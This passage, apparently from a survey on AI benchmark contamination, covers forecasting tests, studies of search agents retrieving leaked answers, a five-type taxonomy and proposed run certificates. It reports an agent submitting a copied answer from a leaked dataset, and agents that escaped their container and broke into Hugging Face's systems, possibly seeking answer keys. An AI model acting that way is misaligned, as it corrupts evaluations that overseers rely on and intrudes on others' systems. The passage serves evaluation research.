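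Forecasting questions have grading dependence, since nobody can determine the correct answer in advance. This is a defect in WebQSP, but it protects forecasting benchmarks. On 1 March there is no answer to steal, crack or find in training data, so the evaluator can publish every question. The output does need protection, because a developer could change a forecast after the event. To prevent this, the developer can publish a hash in March of the forecast combined with a long, secret random string, which stops anyone from working out the forecast by trying every percentage.

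This prevents what *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls temporal contamination. A model trained after the port reopened may simply remember the outcome. Checking the training data for copies of the question would not reveal the problem, because a news report about the port contains the answer but not the question.

The main drawback is that the evaluator has to wait until June for the result, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Small differences between models also take many questions to detect. Suppose the true probability of every event is 50%, and one model always says 50% while another always says 60%. The second model's Brier score is worse by an average of 0.01, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The evaluator needs about 400 independent questions before the average gap is twice its standard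 error. Questions about the same election or war are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

The questions also can't be reused for later models, because a model released in July could look up the outcomes of the March test or have learned them in training. Models released in different months therefore answer different questions, as in the live rounds of Dynabench. Even models that take the same test need to answer on the same day, since a model that answers later could find more recent news.

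An evaluator can avoid the wait by asking about events that happened after the model's training ended. But outsiders usually can't verify when training ended, and a model with web access could look up the outcome. Forecasting also measures only one kind of ability, so it can't replace a test of whether an agent can find an enrolment figure or train a model on a table of data.

### Agents that find the answers during a test

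Models can also find existing answers to ordinary test questions. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks that were not designed for search. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, and GPQA has hard science questions. The researchers recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted an attempt as contaminated if any source was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models.

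| Benchmark | Contaminated attempts | Accuracy on these attempts, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | Over 10 points higher for one agent and 20 for another |
| SimpleQA | 1.0% to 1.2% | About 7 points higher for two agents, 1.3 for the third |
| GPQA | 1.9% to 4.2% | No higher |

Some of the copies came from third parties. Anyone with permission to download a restricted dataset can upload it again without the restriction. In one run on HLE, an agent calculated an answer, found a different one in such a copy and submitted the copied answer, which was correct.

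The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the copies raised the overall HLE score by about half a point ($0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5$). That is less than the 2.2-point gap they mention between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but it could reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

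Blocking one website doesn't remove every copy of a benchmark's answers. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell further below their usual level. Later pages may have contained answers, although some may just have had useful information. The filter relied on dates in the pages' metadata and could let through pages without one. A forecasting test on past events that used this kind of filter would have the same weakness.

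Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for copies anywhere on the web. They point out that a page on Hugging Face may contain questions without answers, while an exam-preparation site may contain both. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and had a language model judge whether the retrieved pages revealed the answer. The table shows the share of questions for which the pages revealed the answer, calculated from the paper's counts.

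| Questions | Answer retrieved |
|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 2.7% |
| HLE, medical subset | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the older sets have more leaks because websites have had longer to copy them. MedMCQA and MedQA also come from medical exams, which students and teachers repost.

The paper estimates that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. The 4% figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 HLE questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no search returned a suspicious web address (20.8%). But the judge found leaked answers for only three of the 149, and those three could raise the score by at most 2 points. The questions with suspicious addresses may also have been easier for this agent.

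Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. Its creators confirmed that ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve them. Using the web is part of the ability such a test measures, so piecing an answer together from several pages is legitimate, but finding a page that lists the question with its answer would still be a shortcut.

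An agent may even attack other systems during a test. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their container in July 2026 then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. OpenAI (2026) first reported that they had obtained test solutions, but Angulo and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer.

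### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by the defence it gets past. The examples below are invented, except for the acne trial and the port, which appeared earlier.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct | The test question, in any wording | Training data includes the acne-trial question and "90" | Keep the test private |
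| 2. Derivative | The source behind the question | Training data includes the NIH page | Ask questions that combine several sources |
| 3. Temporal | The outcome of an event | Training data includes news of the port's reopening | Ask about events that are still undecided when training ends |
| 4. Distributional | The pattern of the questions | The model has practised on thousands of nearly identical puzzles | Change names and numbers, then compare the scores |
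| 5. Acquired | The answer, during the test | A web search finds a copy of the test | Isolate the agent and review what it did |

A defence against one type may not stop the next. The source for a private question about the acne trial is still on the public web. A new question about next month's weather may follow a pattern the model has practised many times. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a private test set blocks only the first of the five routes.

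This is a little too strong for the fifth type. An agent can't find a test online that was never posted there, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend private tests. But an agent could still find an answer in files left on its machine, or break into the place where the evaluator keeps the answers. And once someone posts the test online, it is no longer private.

Whether something counts as contamination also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Without web access, GPT-4 answered some GAIA questions for which the annotators had used a browser, mostly because it had memorized the necessary facts. Mialon and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether an assistant can answer by any means. If a developer cited the same score as evidence of skill in web research, the memorized facts would be contamination of the second type.

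The first four types depend on the benchmark and the model's training data, so an evaluator can assess them before a test begins. The fifth depends on what happens during the test, so a label on MedQA or HLE can't show which agents' results to trust. Tongyi Deep Research retrieved leaked answers for 2.7% of MedQA questions, but Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from the same benchmark. Han and colleagues found that the agents they tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

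Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever publishes a score to certify that particular run. The certificate would state:

- whether the agent had network access
- whether the evaluator had removed answers from the agent's environment
- whether anyone had reviewed the transcript
- whether a system outside the environment had checked that the agent stayed inside

The last check is separate because an agent that has broken out may be able to alter its own transcript. An instruction not to look up answers doesn't count as a control, because it only works if the model being tested follows it. Terminal-Bench 3.0 combines open internet access with such an instruction, so it would need other evidence to meet this standard. For each type of contamination, the publisher can answer "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Outsiders often can't check the answer, so a publisher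 could issue a false certificate.

Few publishers provide this information now. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and none of the 38 documents in the final analysis addressed all five types. Of the 21 that described systems with access to information beyond their own weights, only one fully reported a control against the fifth type.

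The two readers gave the same code for that type in only 55% of the documents used to measure agreement, and ten of their eighteen remaining disagreements were about whether it applied at all. Angulo and colleagues have since replaced their written guidance with a fixed rule. The type applies if the system can reach a lasting set of files, a network or anything else outside its weights, and it counts as controlled only if the evaluator has covered every such route. They have not yet tested whether people apply the new rule more consistently.
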